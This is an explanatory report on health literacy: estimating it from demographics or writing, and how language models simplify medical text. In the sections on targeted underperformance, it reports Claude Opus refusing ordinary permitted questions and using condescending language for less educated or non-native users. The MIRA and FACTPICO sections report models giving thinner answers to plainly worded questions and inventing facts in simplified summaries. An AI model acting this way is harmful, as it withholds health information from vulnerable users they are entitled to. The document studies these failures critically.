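Schooling is quick to ask about. Among the rheumatology patients in *How Well Do Patients Understand Written Instructions?*, years of school correlated with TOFHLA scores at 0.42, so schooling accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores. REALM correlated slightly less, at 0.39, even though it is itself a health literacy test. Years of school can also overstate what a person learned. *Levels of health literacy and English comprehension in patients*, a study at South African clinics, found a significant difference between the highest grade patients had completed and the grade at which they understood English.

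A formula can estimate literacy from schooling and other facts about a person. The best known is the Demographic Assessment for Health Literacy (DAHL), which Amresh Hanchate of Boston University presents in the Institute of Medicine's *Measures of Health Literacy* (2009). Using data from about 3,000 older Americans who had taken the short TOFHLA, Hanchate and his colleagues calculated how strongly age, education, sex and race or ethnicity predicted the score, and used the results as weights. Anyone who knows those four facts about a person can then calculate a score without giving a test. The lowest quarter of scores count as limited literacy.

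Given one person with limited literacy and one without, the formula ranks the pair correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It puts 79% of people in the right category, but labeling everyone adequate would be right about 75% of the time, because about three quarters of the sample had adequate literacy.

The test and the formula each put a quarter of people in the low-literacy group, so the 21% of people the formula mislabels must split evenly between those wrongly flagged (10.5%) and those missed (10.5%). The formula therefore misses about 42% of people with limited literacy, and about 42% of the people it flags don't have limited literacy.

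DAHL is meant to estimate missing literacy scores in surveys that didn't test literacy, and Hanchate states that it is not for assessing individuals. Errors about individuals matter much less in an average over thousands. People with inadequate TOFHLA scores had 1.77 times the odds of reporting fair or poor health, and DAHL's estimate from the same data was 1.78. The two figures were further apart for diabetes (1.37 against 1.08).

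More facts about a person improve the guess only a little. At the same workshop, Nicole Lurie of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, presented a model based on 18,541 adults in the 2003 US literacy assessment. It used nine characteristics, including income, marital status and the language spoken at home. Together they explained 30% of the variation in scores, while education alone explained 16%. A prediction's typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share, and √(1 − 0.298) is 0.84, so using all nine characteristics makes the typical error only 16% smaller than guessing the national average for everyone.

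### A rule based on college, and one based on race

Schillinger and colleagues, whose study of messages between diabetes patients and doctors favoured matching, report education and race by literacy level for 4,331 patients, 1,560 with low literacy and 2,771 with high literacy. These counts can be used to test a crude rule for guessing literacy.

Suppose a system labels everyone without any college education as having low health literacy. It flags 1,397 patients, of whom 601 (43%) actually have low health literacy. The other 796 would get simplified text because of their schooling. The system also misses the 959 patients with low health literacy who went to college, who make up 61% of all patients with low health literacy.

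A rule that labels every non-White patient as having low literacy does worse in most respects. It flags 2,924 people, of whom 1,129 (39%) have low literacy, compared with 36% if patients were picked at random.

| Rule | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who are low | Low-literacy patients missed | Correct labels overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone without college | 1,397 | 601 (43%) | 959 (61%) | 59% |
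| Flag everyone who is not White | 2,924 | 1,129 (39%) | 431 (28%) | 49% |
| Flag nobody | 0 | – | 1,560 (100%) | 64% |

The race rule misses fewer low-literacy patients only because it flags two thirds of all patients. Both rules produce more wrong labels than flagging nobody. Neither rule makes it safe to give anyone the harder text. Among patients with some college, 67% had high literacy, as did 69% of White patients. Both figures are below the 77% that the snacking trial suggests is needed.

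The "low" label in this example is a guess that a classifier made from the patients' messages. Random errors by the classifier would make education and race look like weaker predictors of health literacy than they are. If the classifier instead mistakes polished writing, which people learn at school, for health literacy, education would look like a stronger predictor than it is.

### Why group averages say little about one person

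Groups do differ in health literacy, even though these rules are weak. In the 2003 US assessment, 58% of African Americans and 28% of white adults had basic or below-basic health literacy, according to *Black Men and Health Literacy*. This large difference matters to a health department deciding where to spend money. But a system that treated every African American adult as having low health literacy would be wrong about 42% of them, and one that treated every white adult as skilled would be wrong about 28%.

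Guessing a reader's health literacy from their group is unreliable because people within a group differ from each other more than the groups' averages do. *Assessment of Factors Associated With Parental Perceptions of Voluntary Decisions* gives health literacy scores for 97 parents of children with leukaemia. Parents with a high school education or less averaged 3.41 and those with some college averaged 4.58, and the difference between education levels was highly significant. The standard deviations, which measure the spread within each group, were 1.12 and 1.43, about as large as the gap between the averages. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random parent from the less educated group would outscore a random parent from the other group about one time in four.

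How often a guess about one person is right depends on how much the groups overlap, and a larger study doesn't reduce the overlap. Statistical significance indicates only that two averages probably differ, and with enough people even a tiny difference becomes significant.

### Classifiers trained on patients' messages

A person's own writing should be better evidence than their race or schooling, because it comes from that person. The ECLIPPSE project, which supplied the labels in the example above, was the first to estimate health literacy this way. *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy* (Balyan, Crossley and colleagues, 2019) describes the project's first version, which used 283,216 messages that 6,941 diabetes patients had sent to their doctors. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict, from 185 features of the patients' language,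 how they had answered questions such as how often they needed help reading health materials. On patients held back from training, the three classifiers ranked pairs of patients correctly between 61% and 74% of the time.

The project trained the later version of the classifier, which Schillinger and colleagues used, on two experts' ratings instead of the patients' own answers. It ranked pairs correctly 87% of the time when compared with the experts' ratings, but only 58% of the time when compared with patients' own reports of their difficulties, where guessing would get 50%. Another of the project's classifiers ranked 86% of pairs correctly when compared with patients' reports and 71% when compared with the experts' ratings.

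So each classifier mostly reproduces the kind of judgement it learned from, and the two kinds differ. Neither is obviously right, because self-report matches tested skills poorly, and the experts gave high ratings for "clear mastery of written English", though a person can understand a leaflet without it. Even so, patients with a low label took their medicines less reliably, had worse blood sugar control and went to the emergency room more often.

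Whether a "high" label is reliable enough depends on whether literacy is judged by experts or by patients themselves. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves and 36% of patients have low literacy, about 87% of patients labeled "high" would have high literacy by the experts' standard, well above 77%. By the patients' own reports, the same rough calculation gives 69%.

The project also checked the classifier separately for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander patients. It ranked pairs correctly 82% to 89% of the time in every group, and the links with health were consistent across groups. This is reassuring, and more checking than most such tools get. But if the experts gave lower ratings to a dialect, the classifier would learn to do the same and still agree with them, so the links with health are better evidence of fairness than agreement with the experts is.

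### What else misleads a guess from writing

Balyan and colleagues expected the writing of patients with high health literacy to have more varied vocabulary, more adjectives, more small grammatical words such as "the", and fewer present-tense verbs, among other features. A cardiologist who types "chest hurts, took 2 aspirin, still bad" on a phone shows few of these features and could be misjudged as having low health literacy.

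Writing in a second language can also make a reader's literacy look lower than it is. Russian and Korean have no word for "the", and people who grew up speaking them often leave it out in English. Tests can also mistake weak English for low literacy. In *Predictors of English Health Literacy among U.S. Hispanic Immigrants*, 144 Hispanic immigrants took the TOFHLA in English. Those with weaker English averaged about 55 out of 100, and those with stronger English averaged about 73. A low score may mean that someone needs a Spanish leaflet rather than a simpler English one. We can't tell from ECLIPPSE how much second-language writing affects a classifier, because the researchers removed messages in other languages and only 2.3% of the patients in the 2021 study reported any difficulty with English.

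Dialect can lower the count of grammatical words too. "My leg swollen" is correct in African American English, which allows speakers to leave out "is". Software that treats missing words as a sign of low literacy would penalize writers for following the rules of their dialect.

Stress may lower a person's health literacy for a while, so a guess of low literacy may be right at the time. A parent who sends a garbled message at 3 a.m. about a feverish baby probably needs short, plain instructions. But it would be a mistake to store that guess and use it a month later, when the same parent calmly asks how vaccines work.

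Sometimes the writer isn't the reader. The ECLIPPSE researchers removed messages that caregivers had written on a patient's behalf, but a chatbot may not know that a daughter is typing for her father, and would then fit his answer to her literacy. Someone may also have a language model polish their message first, which hides how they write.

Finally, guessing a reader's literacy from their messages requires enough text. The typical patient in the 2021 study had sent 14 messages totalling 784 words, and the researchers excluded anyone who had written fewer than 50 words. Many questions to a chatbot are shorter than that.

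### Guesses by language models

A chatbot can use the same clues as ECLIPPSE's software, plus anything the user has mentioned about work, age or schooling. Fuentes and Mueller showed that a model can hold an internal estimate of the user's expertise that changes how hard its answers are to read. Their experiment couldn't measure how often such an estimate is right, because they added personal details to prepared questions and had no real users to test.

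One reason to expect language models to outperform the older classifiers is that they respond to meaning as well as style. If a user asks whether "twice daily" means taking two pills at once, that is direct evidence of a misunderstanding, however well the question is spelled. Because health literacy varies by topic, evidence about a specific instruction is also more useful than a general label.

A chatbot that knows a user's age, schooling and ethnicity could estimate their literacy in a way similar to DAHL, but with weights that nobody chose or checked. Training a model on clinicians' notes would introduce a different error, because the notes record clinicians' impressions of patients' literacy, which are often wrong.

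Measuring how accurately a chatbot guesses health literacy would require having it guess for real users and then testing them, and the result would depend on the test. In *Navigating Health Literacy*, the same 100 surgical patients took several tests. The Newest Vital Sign classified 82 of them as having inadequate health literacy, and the short TOFHLA classified 49 that way. A model whose guesses matched one of these tests perfectly would still disagree with the other on at least 33 of the patients.

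## What do readers lose when a model writes for low literacy?

A skilled reader who gets the plain version by mistake loses very little if it contains the same facts as the technical one, but often it doesn't. When facts are missing, readers who need plain wording can lose more, because they are less likely to know them already. Models sometimes omit facts when asked to simplify a text, and sometimes because of how a user writes or what they mention about themselves.

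### Errors in requested simplifications

Suppose a hospital leaflet tells patients to stop their blood thinner five days before surgery unless their cardiologist disagrees. A model that simplifies the leaflet might leave out the exception, add a false reason, or change "five days before" to "the week of".

The most detailed study of such errors used models now several generations old. In *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca write plain summaries of 115 abstracts of randomised medical trials. Two fifth-year medical students checked whether the 345 summaries correctly described the patients, the treatment, what the researchers compared it with, and the results. They also checked the explanations the models had added.

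One of the trials compared general advice on healthy eating with several kinds of personalized advice, one of which took account of a gene linked to heart disease. GPT-4's summary left out the general advice and described the trial as a test of whether people who know they carry the gene eat better. The summary reads well, but without the comparison group, readers can't tell from it what the trial found.

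GPT-4 put at least one false addition in 36 of its 115 summaries, Llama 2 in 44 and Alpaca in only 8. Alpaca mostly copied some sentences and deleted others, so it had few chances to invent anything, and its summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts. GPT-4 reworded and explained, which lowered the reading level by nearly three grades. Explaining means adding things the original doesn't contain, such as GPT-4's correct note that whiplash is an injury from a hard jerk of the head. Explanations are therefore a likely place for invented facts, but they are also probably what helped readers most in the trials of discharge letters.

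Some of the false additions made a finding sound more certain than it was. One abstract described a study of whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama 2 wrote that the drug "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones", presenting an open question about rats as a fact, apparently about people. Another abstract called morphine injections "possibly a better option" than steroids for knee arthritis. GPT-4 turned this into a suggestion for "granny or grandpa".

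Researchers have looked for omissions less often than for false statements. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials* covers 31 studies of rewritten patient leaflets, of which 16 checked accuracy and only 6 checked how much of the content was kept. In one of the six, 95% of GPT-4's versions kept at least three quarters of the information, compared with 68% of Gemini's. Versions that met this standard could still omit up to a quarter of the information. In other studies, GPT-3.5 kept 80% of the content on average and cut 9% of its texts short.

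The review reports accuracy ranging from 48% to 100%, but the lowest figure comes from ratings that combined accuracy with suitability, and the experts in that study judged at most 14% of the texts inaccurate. Eight studies found no factual errors in GPT-4's versions. The clear exception is a study of Spanish leaflets about orthopaedics, which rated only 52% of GPT-4's versions factually correct.

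Some of the more reassuring results come from software that measures how similar two texts are. In four analyses, GPT-4's versions scored as "near identical" to the originals. A simple form of this calculation, which compares the words in each text, gives "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine" and "Take ibuprofen with this medicine" a similarity of 5 / √(7 × 5) = 0.85, where 1 means identical, although the second could put a patient in hospital. In a full-length leaflet, dropping "do not" would barely affect the score.

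### Do newer models make fewer errors?

Newer models seem to make up less information, although the evidence is patchy. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) describes a test in which research teams used their systems to rewrite medical abstracts for the public. The best models were very accurate when they worked from the original abstract. Systems still made large, convincing fabrications, even when they had only one line to rewrite.

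In a 2026 study, two neuroradiologists checked a model's simplified scan reports for omissions, invented content and imprecise wording. They found low rates of clinically relevant errors, according to *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*, a post from Massachusetts General Hospital's research institute that doesn't give the rates. Research on simplifying radiology reports also covers few companies' models, with 35 of the 38 studies in the review *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* using OpenAI's GPT models.

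A team at the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid had more trouble with small models. According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), accessibility experts wrote three plain versions of each of 50 medical reports, and the team used these to train and test models from four families. All four families removed details that patients need, invented or altered facts, and sometimes wrote fragmented sentences. The article gives no error rates. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the findings mainly matter to hospitals that want to run a small model on their own computers.

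Writing for one particular person may bring some of the inventions back, as *ReLay*'s check of personalized summaries suggested.

### Thinner answers to plainer questions

A model can also leave out information when nobody has asked for a simpler answer. Information dilution is when an answer is accurate and fluent but lacks facts, thresholds or next steps that another user would have received. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *MIRA* by asking models the same medical questions in different words.

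They began with 60 low-risk questions on subjects from vaccines to osteoporosis. Each question had eight versions, which differed in language (English or Chinese), tone (formal or casual) and vocabulary (technical or plain). In a question about the HPV vaccine, for example, the technical wording was "mechanism of immune protection" and the plain wording was "how does it help protect the body". The researchers also used three kinds of opening and three framings, in which the message cited a medical authority, included a line such as "I know you're not a doctor", or did neither. The total was 60 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 prompts.

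Five models answered every prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and the older Llama 3.3. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the 21,600 answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) against a checklist the researchers had drawn up for each question from medical guidelines. The checklist for folic acid in pregnancy includes the standard dose of 0.4 mg a day, when to start and stop taking it, the higher dose for women at high risk, and how it protects the baby.

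The models almost never refused to answer or buried an answer in disclaimers. Two medically trained team members checked 230 answers for accuracy and found no errors, which suggests a true error rate below about 1.3%. But the answers to plain questions contained less information. The study's main score, which rises when an answer omits or blurs something users need to judge their own situation, was 0.117 points higher, meaning worse, for plain questions. Scores for completeness and practical next steps were also worse, by 0.099 and 0.078 points. All five models had a worse main score for plain questions in both languages.

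These averages combine many answers that didn't change with a few that changed a lot. Depending on the model, 17% to 26% of answers to plain questions scored at least one point worse than the answer to the matching technical question, and 1% to 3% scored at least two points worse. Some of this is ordinary variation between answers. Plain wording makes a worse answer more likely, but it can also lead to a better one. For GPT-5.4, about 510 of the 2,160 answers to plain questions scored worse, 53 of them by two points or more, for a combined loss of at least 563 points. Its average gap of 0.158 points amounts to a net loss of only about 341 points, so other plain questions must have gained at least 220 or so points over their technical versions.

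Two pairs of GPT-5.4's answers to questions in Chinese show what a difference of one or two points can mean. When the question about caffeine in pregnancy used technical words, the model explained that a fetus clears caffeine slowly. Its answer to the plain version left this out and scored one point worse. The other question was about choosing foods with a low glycaemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. The answer to the technical version gave the cutoff, 55 or below, and its connection with blood sugar after meals. The answer to the plain version gave neither and scored two points worse. The second omission matters more, because readers need the cutoff to compare foods in a shop but can learn how much coffee is safe without knowing how a fetus clears caffeine.

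Vocabulary affected the main score, but casual tone made no measurable difference. However, a question in plainer words can also be less precise. One of the 60 questions is about how to score the GAD-7, a common anxiety questionnaire. The plain English versions describe it as a scale or checklist with seven questions. The plain Chinese versions don't mention the number seven, so a model can't be sure which questionnaire the user means, though a complete answer presumably requires its scoring rules. Part of the gap may come from this missing information. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that models infer low expertise and then oversimplify. Under either explanation, a user who doesn't know the name of a test is likely to get a less useful answer about it.

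The choice of model matters much more than the phrasing. Llama 3.3's answers scored 0.79 points worse than DeepSeek's on average, nearly seven times the effect of plain wording. Medical training doesn't guarantee complete answers. Med42, a small medical model, left serious gaps in 35% of its answers, compared with 8% for HuatuoGPT-3, another medical model. Users can't reliably get better answers by citing a medical authority, which made the English answers 0.116 points worse. Four of the five general models gave fuller answers in Chinese than in English.

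The grading may also explain some of the gap. The model that graded the answers gave the same main score as human graders for 82% of a sample and was within one point for the rest. Random disagreements mostly cancel out over thousands of answers. But if the grading model marked content as missing because the wording was simple, it would produce a gap even where the content was the same. The team checked whether the grading model favoured GPT-5.4 and found no sign of it, but they report no similar check for bias against plainly worded answers.

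The researchers also tested the models on 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that did worse on the researchers' prompts tended to do worse on these posts too, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.87. This supports using MIRA to compare models, but it doesn't show that less literate people get less information. The paper's plain English examples are complete, correctly spelled sentences, unlike many real messages. No patients read the answers, so the study can't show whether the missing information affected anyone's decisions.

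All 60 questions in MIRA asked for low-risk information. It didn't test treatment decisions, where a change in advice would be more serious. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues studied how non-clinical information affects models' clinical decisions. Xu and colleagues cite that work among the evidence that different groups of users get unequal medical information.

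### Instructing a model to keep the facts

Xu and colleagues then repeated the test with a standing instruction in the prompt that a user's wording should affect only the language of the answer, not its medical content. They also told the models to give plain explanations, risk boundaries and specific next steps, and not to use stock disclaimers or unexplained advice to see a doctor. In the table, lower scores are better.

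| Model | Main score, no instruction | Extra loss for plain questions, no instruction | Main score with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.295 | 0.158 | 2.268 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.323 | 0.150 | 2.139 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.245 | 0.090 | 2.117 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.159 | 0.097 | 2.213 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.947 | 0.100 | 2.883 |

Claude's score improved by about 8% and Qwen's by about 6%. GPT-5.4 and Llama improved only slightly, and DeepSeek got worse. With the instruction, 892 of DeepSeek's 4,320 answers had a worse main score and 683 had a better one. In an answer about hives, for instance, the instruction led DeepSeek to add the warning signs of an emergency but drop the explanation of how the reaction works and why antihistamines help. Many patients would prefer that answer, even though it scored worse. An answer about osteoporosis left out the bone-density threshold, and that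 omission is harder to defend.

The instruction itself may have caused some of these losses. It prohibited "complex mechanism explanations" for simple, low-risk questions. All 60 questions were low-risk, yet the researchers' checklists often required a mechanism. DeepSeek may have followed this part more closely than the other models did.

The scores with the instruction are also averages over technical and plain questions, so they don't show whether the gap between the two narrowed. If an instruction improves both kinds of answer equally, users who ask in plain words get a better answer than before, but still a worse one than users who ask in technical terms.

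### When users describe their background

A model may also have information about the user's schooling or origins, because the user mentioned it or the chatbot stored it from an earlier conversation. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested the effect of such details by putting a short biography before each multiple-choice question. One biography described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, another Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'", and another Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village and writes in imperfect English. The test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which is based on common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

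GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small version of Llama 3 all gave fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ, the drop for less educated users was clear only for Claude. Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in much more than schooling, including their hobbies, so the researchers also wrote pairs of nearly identical biographies in which only the level of education changed. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions that each model answered correctly for these users.

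| Model | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

With these better-matched biographies, education made no real difference to GPT-4's performance. Claude scored about 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian user than for the more educated one. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography than with none, and it did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one, so the extra text itself may have confused it. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama 3 did slightly better with each of the four biographies than with none. The paper's general claim that models underperform for vulnerable users is therefore convincing for Claude Opus but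 much less so for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

Refusals account for part of Claude's drop, because the researchers counted a refusal as a failure to answer correctly. Across both tests, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused fewer than 2% of questions from the same users. Claude declined to tell one user from a Russian village on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs and suggested asking a doctor, but it answered the same question correctly for other users. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

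Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training with human ratings may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and training may discourage a model from answering people who seem at risk of being misled. They didn't test either explanation.

The biographies are also caricatures, as the researchers acknowledge, and few people tell a chatbot their life story. But memory features that store personal details make the set-up less artificial, since they can give a model a kind of biography without the user typing one. All three models are now long out of date. The near absence of refusals in MIRA is encouraging, but MIRA varied the wording of low-risk questions and used no biographies, so it didn't repeat this experiment.

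### Why readers seldom notice an omission

Omissions are harder to notice than refusals or false statements because they leave nothing on the page to check. A user who gets a refusal knows that the question is still open and can ask someone else, and a pharmacist or relative may spot a false statement. Xu and colleagues could find the missing glycaemic cutoff because they had a checklist and the answer to the technical version of the question, but an ordinary user has only the one answer.

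*Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* points out that older, rule-based programs for simplifying medical text tended to make grammatical mistakes but keep the facts right. Language models tend to write fluently but make factual mistakes, so readers can't take smooth sentences as a sign that the content is sound. Google's trial showed that easy text can also make people more confident without teaching them much more.

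Readers who already know that a cutoff exists are the most likely to notice when an answer leaves it out. They are also more likely to use technical terms in their questions, and so to get an answer that includes it.

A reader told to choose foods with a low glycaemic index may wonder how low and can ask, but a missing warning is much harder to notice. Suppose a model simplifies a leaflet for patients going home after surgery. It keeps the advice to call about fever or bleeding but drops the line about a swollen calf, which can be a sign of a blood clot. A patient whose calf swells may check the list, find nothing about it and decide not to call. For this patient, the shortened list is worse than no list, because without one they might have phoned to ask.

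Joseph and colleagues compared several automatic accuracy checks with the medical students' ratings. The checks could identify which models were more accurate overall, but they were poor at identifying which summaries had errors. Testing only for false statements would also miss information dilution altogether, since all 230 of the answers that MIRA's team checked would pass.

### When less information may be better

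Some readers may be better off with a shorter answer, even if it leaves things out. The shortest summaries that Guo and colleagues tested were also the best understood, and the very full explanations in August and colleagues' third study helped only the readers least familiar with the topic. Patients who have just had bad news may take in very little, and if they are given a list of twelve facts, they could miss the two they need that evening.

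MIRA's checklists reward details few patients would use, such as how a fetus processes caffeine, so an answer with a worse score may sometimes be the better one. Xu and colleagues warn that their results are not direct evidence of clinical harm.

But this defence works only if the model cuts what the reader needs least, and MIRA's results give little reason to assume it does. Answers to plain questions were worse on practical next steps as well as on background detail. A short answer could keep the glycaemic cutoff and omit the biochemistry, since leaving out the cutoff saves only a few words and makes the rest of the advice hard to follow.

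A plain question isn't a request for less information. Someone who asks what ages can get the HPV shot may never have heard the word "valent", but they want to know whether they are too old for it, just as a nurse would. The benefits of a short answer can't justify Claude Opus giving wrong answers, or none, to users with little education.

Researchers could test the defence by showing people with low health literacy one answer from a MIRA matched pair and asking what they would do next, such as which food they would buy or when they would call a doctor. If people did equally well with the less detailed answers, most of the dilution MIRA measured would be harmless. Until then, it seems reasonable to treat leaving out a mechanism as a small loss, and leaving out a threshold, warning sign or next step as a serious one.

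## When does adapting to an audience become stereotyping?

A missing warning sign can hurt any reader. If a model drops it because the user seemed old, foreign or poorly educated, the omission is also unfair. Stereotyping means treating a person according to a belief about a group, without checking whether the belief is true of that person. A hospital that prints every leaflet in plain language doesn't do this. A chatbot that gives shorter answers to people whose English sounds foreign probably does. Many cases are less clear, and three questions help with them:

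1. What is the adaptation based on: something this person has said, done or asked for, or a group they seem to belong to?
2. What does it change: the wording or the facts?
3. Can the reader see the change and undo it?

An adaptation becomes a stereotype when it relies on the reader's group without checking the individual. The harm depends on what the adaptation changes and whether the reader can reverse it. If a mistaken assumption about the reader only shortens the sentences, the reader loses little information, and a reader who notices the change and can switch it off can correct the mistake.

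| Case | Based on | Changes | Can the reader see and undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain leaflet for everyone | Nothing about the reader | Wording, if the writer keeps the facts | Nothing to undo |
| Patient asks a chatbot to explain something simply | The person's request | Wording, and sometimes facts | Yes, but missing facts are hard to spot |
| Clinic asks how confident patients are with forms, then offers some a pharmacist's help | The person's answers | Adds help | Yes, patients can decline |
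| "Simple version for seniors" | Age group | Wording, and often facts | Only if the full version is next to it |
| Chatbot shortens answers for non-native speakers | Language group, guessed from writing | Facts | No |

The seniors' version treats age as a sign of reading difficulty. Healthy older people know more words than younger adults but take longer to process them, according to *The two faces of elderspeak* (García, 2026). Replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" because the readers are old therefore addresses a problem they have less often than younger readers do. Larger print would probably help more of them. Age is a good reason to change the medical information only when the medical advice depends on it, as with a vaccine that doctors offer mainly to older people.

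Chatbots do worst at adapting to readers without stereotyping them. Suppose someone writes, "I have fever since two days, can I take paracetamol?" The message suggests that English is the writer's second language, but it doesn't show how much they know about medicine. They may well be a nurse. A short answer such as "Yes, paracetamol is fine for a fever" leaves out the daily maximum and the warning that many cold remedies already contain the drug, both of which the writer needs. The chatbot could instead adapt to the writer's English by avoiding idioms such as "keep an eye on it" or offering the answer in their first language.

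An adaptation can be based on the individual and still go wrong. Okuhara, Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Health literacy reductionism*, use the term "presumed incomprehension" for simplifying or withholding treatment options because of an assumed level of understanding. They cite, for example, interviews with 24 British family doctors, who routinely decided in advance what was relevant to each patient and filtered their explanations, often without checking whether the patient wanted this. The doctors may have known these patients well, so this needn't be stereotyping, but the patients still lost information and had no way of knowing it.

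Okuhara and colleagues accept low health literacy as an explanation when there is independent evidence for it, such as a patient still struggling after a simpler explanation, with enough time, an interpreter and a safe chance to ask questions. A doctor could gather such evidence in a visit or two, but a chatbot can't get it from one misspelled message. Tsai and colleagues' panel of Taiwanese experts warned against judging health literacy by looks, but also wanted health workers to recognise "red flag" behaviours that may suggest a problem. These aims are compatible only if health workers respond to a red flag by asking a question rather than assuming the patient has low health literacy.

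### Simplified speech to older adults

Long before language models, psychologists studied how people simplify their speech for older adults. This style, called elderspeak, resembles baby talk, with short sentences, a high or sing-song voice, pet names such as "sweetie", and "we" in place of "you". *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw and Gordon, 2021) reviewed 83 articles on it. A 1981 study found baby talk in 22% of what nursing home staff said to residents, and three quarters of that baby talk was indistinguishable from speech to two-year-olds. The leading theory is that cues such as white hair or a wheelchair make speakers assume that the listener is less competent.

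A series of experiments at the University of Kansas tested whether speakers adapt to the listener or to a belief about the listener. One person described a route so that another could trace it on a map. Young adults used shorter and simpler sentences with older listeners than with young ones. They might have been reacting to the older listeners' interruptions, so the researchers repeated the experiment with interruptions prohibited, and the young speakers still simplified their speech. Kemper, Othick and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of practicing speech accommodations to older adults*, conclude that the speakers were drawing on stereotypes.

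In both experiments, older listeners traced the routes more accurately with young speakers than with speakers of their own age, yet reported more trouble expressing themselves and understanding what was said. Their better accuracy doesn't prove that simplifying helped, because young and old speakers differ in other ways. The trouble they reported was associated with shorter sentences, slower speech, higher pitch and repetition, but not with simpler grammar.

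In the 1998 experiment, ten young adults did the task on five successive days, each time with a different older partner. By the fifth day their instructions were shorter, simpler, slower and more repetitive. The fifth-day partners were no more accurate than the first-day partners, and rated their own ability to communicate lower. When other young adults practised with young partners, the partners' self-ratings didn't change. The study compared only ten older people from each of the two days, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. A comprehension test alone would not have detected the harm these experiments found.

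Older patients mostly dislike elderspeak when they see it. In *Elderspeak from the perspective of hospitalised geriatric patients*, Friedland, Schönenberg and colleagues (2026) showed 45 patients in Halle, Germany, two videos of the same care scene, one with a nurse using elderspeak and the other with the nurse using neutral speech. Forty patients preferred the neutral version, four had no preference, and one preferred elderspeak because it made them trust the nurse. On a five-point scale, patients' average agreement that they would feel disrespected was 3.96 for elderspeak and 1.16 for neutral speech. One patient said elderspeak was "as if I were no longer quite right in the head". Some would accept "my dear" from a nurse they had known for a long time.

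The elderspeak video combined pet names, "we" and loud, exaggerated speech, so the study can't show whether patients mind short sentences alone. García argues that they generally don't. He says simpler sentences help people follow instructions but start to sound insulting when the speaker adds a sing-song tone, though he presents part of this as a hypothesis to test. His view fits a training programme he describes, in which nursing home staff learned to drop phrases like "we need to take our medicine" and explain tasks more slowly in a neutral voice. Afterwards they completed care with less disruption and relied less on antipsychotic drugs.

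Even well-meant advice on simplifying can lead a writer to drop a fact. *Elderspeak*, a University of Kansas guide written with Kemper, recommends breaking up a long sentence in which a late lunch "made my stomach upset" and the speaker missed a class. The recommended version has three short sentences, one of which starts "My stomach was upset". This version doesn't state that the lunch was the cause, which a doctor would want to know.

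### Shame and literacy screening

Written text has no tone of voice, but readers may feel the same insult if they discover they got the easy version. People with low literacy often feel ashamed already. *Role of Shame and Concealment in Patient-Provider Communication* (Okuhara, Okada and Yokota, 2026) summarises a 1996 study in which 42.6% of patients had inadequate or marginal health literacy. Of those who acknowledged trouble reading, nearly 40% felt ashamed. The study also found that 19% had never told anyone and over 60% avoided seeking help.

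Lyons and Dolezal (2023) argue in *Shame, health literacy and consent* that ashamed patients may pretend to understand and sign consent forms they couldn't read. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on how shame affects consent, but their argument is plausible given how many people hide their trouble with reading. This is also a good reason not to wait for patients to ask for an easier text.

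Shame could make literacy screening harmful too, but most patients in the published studies accept it. Hadden and Kripalani, who favour screening, cite research in which 90% of patients thought it useful for doctors and nurses to know about literacy difficulties. In a follow-up to the 1996 study, 83.7% agreed that it was useful to note them in medical records. Both figures cover all patients, including many with no difficulties to disclose, whereas a record would label the weakest readers, who feel ashamed most often.

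Hadden and Kripalani blame the embarrassment on tools that resemble tests, but one study doesn't fit this explanation neatly. *Use of Social Determinants of Health Screening among Primary Health Care Nurses*, a review, describes a study in which seven US practices gave 282 patients the Newest Vital Sign, the test based on an ice cream label. Patients viewed the screening positively, while staff worried about time, although the test took only three to five minutes. Perhaps answering questions about an ice cream label feels less like a reading exam than pronouncing medical words in front of a stranger.

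Screening questions can also embarrass people. *A radiation therapist's guide to health literacy* cites interviews with 11 US patients, who said the phrase "how often" and the word "help" could be embarrassing. One standard question uses both, asking how often someone helps the patient read hospital materials.

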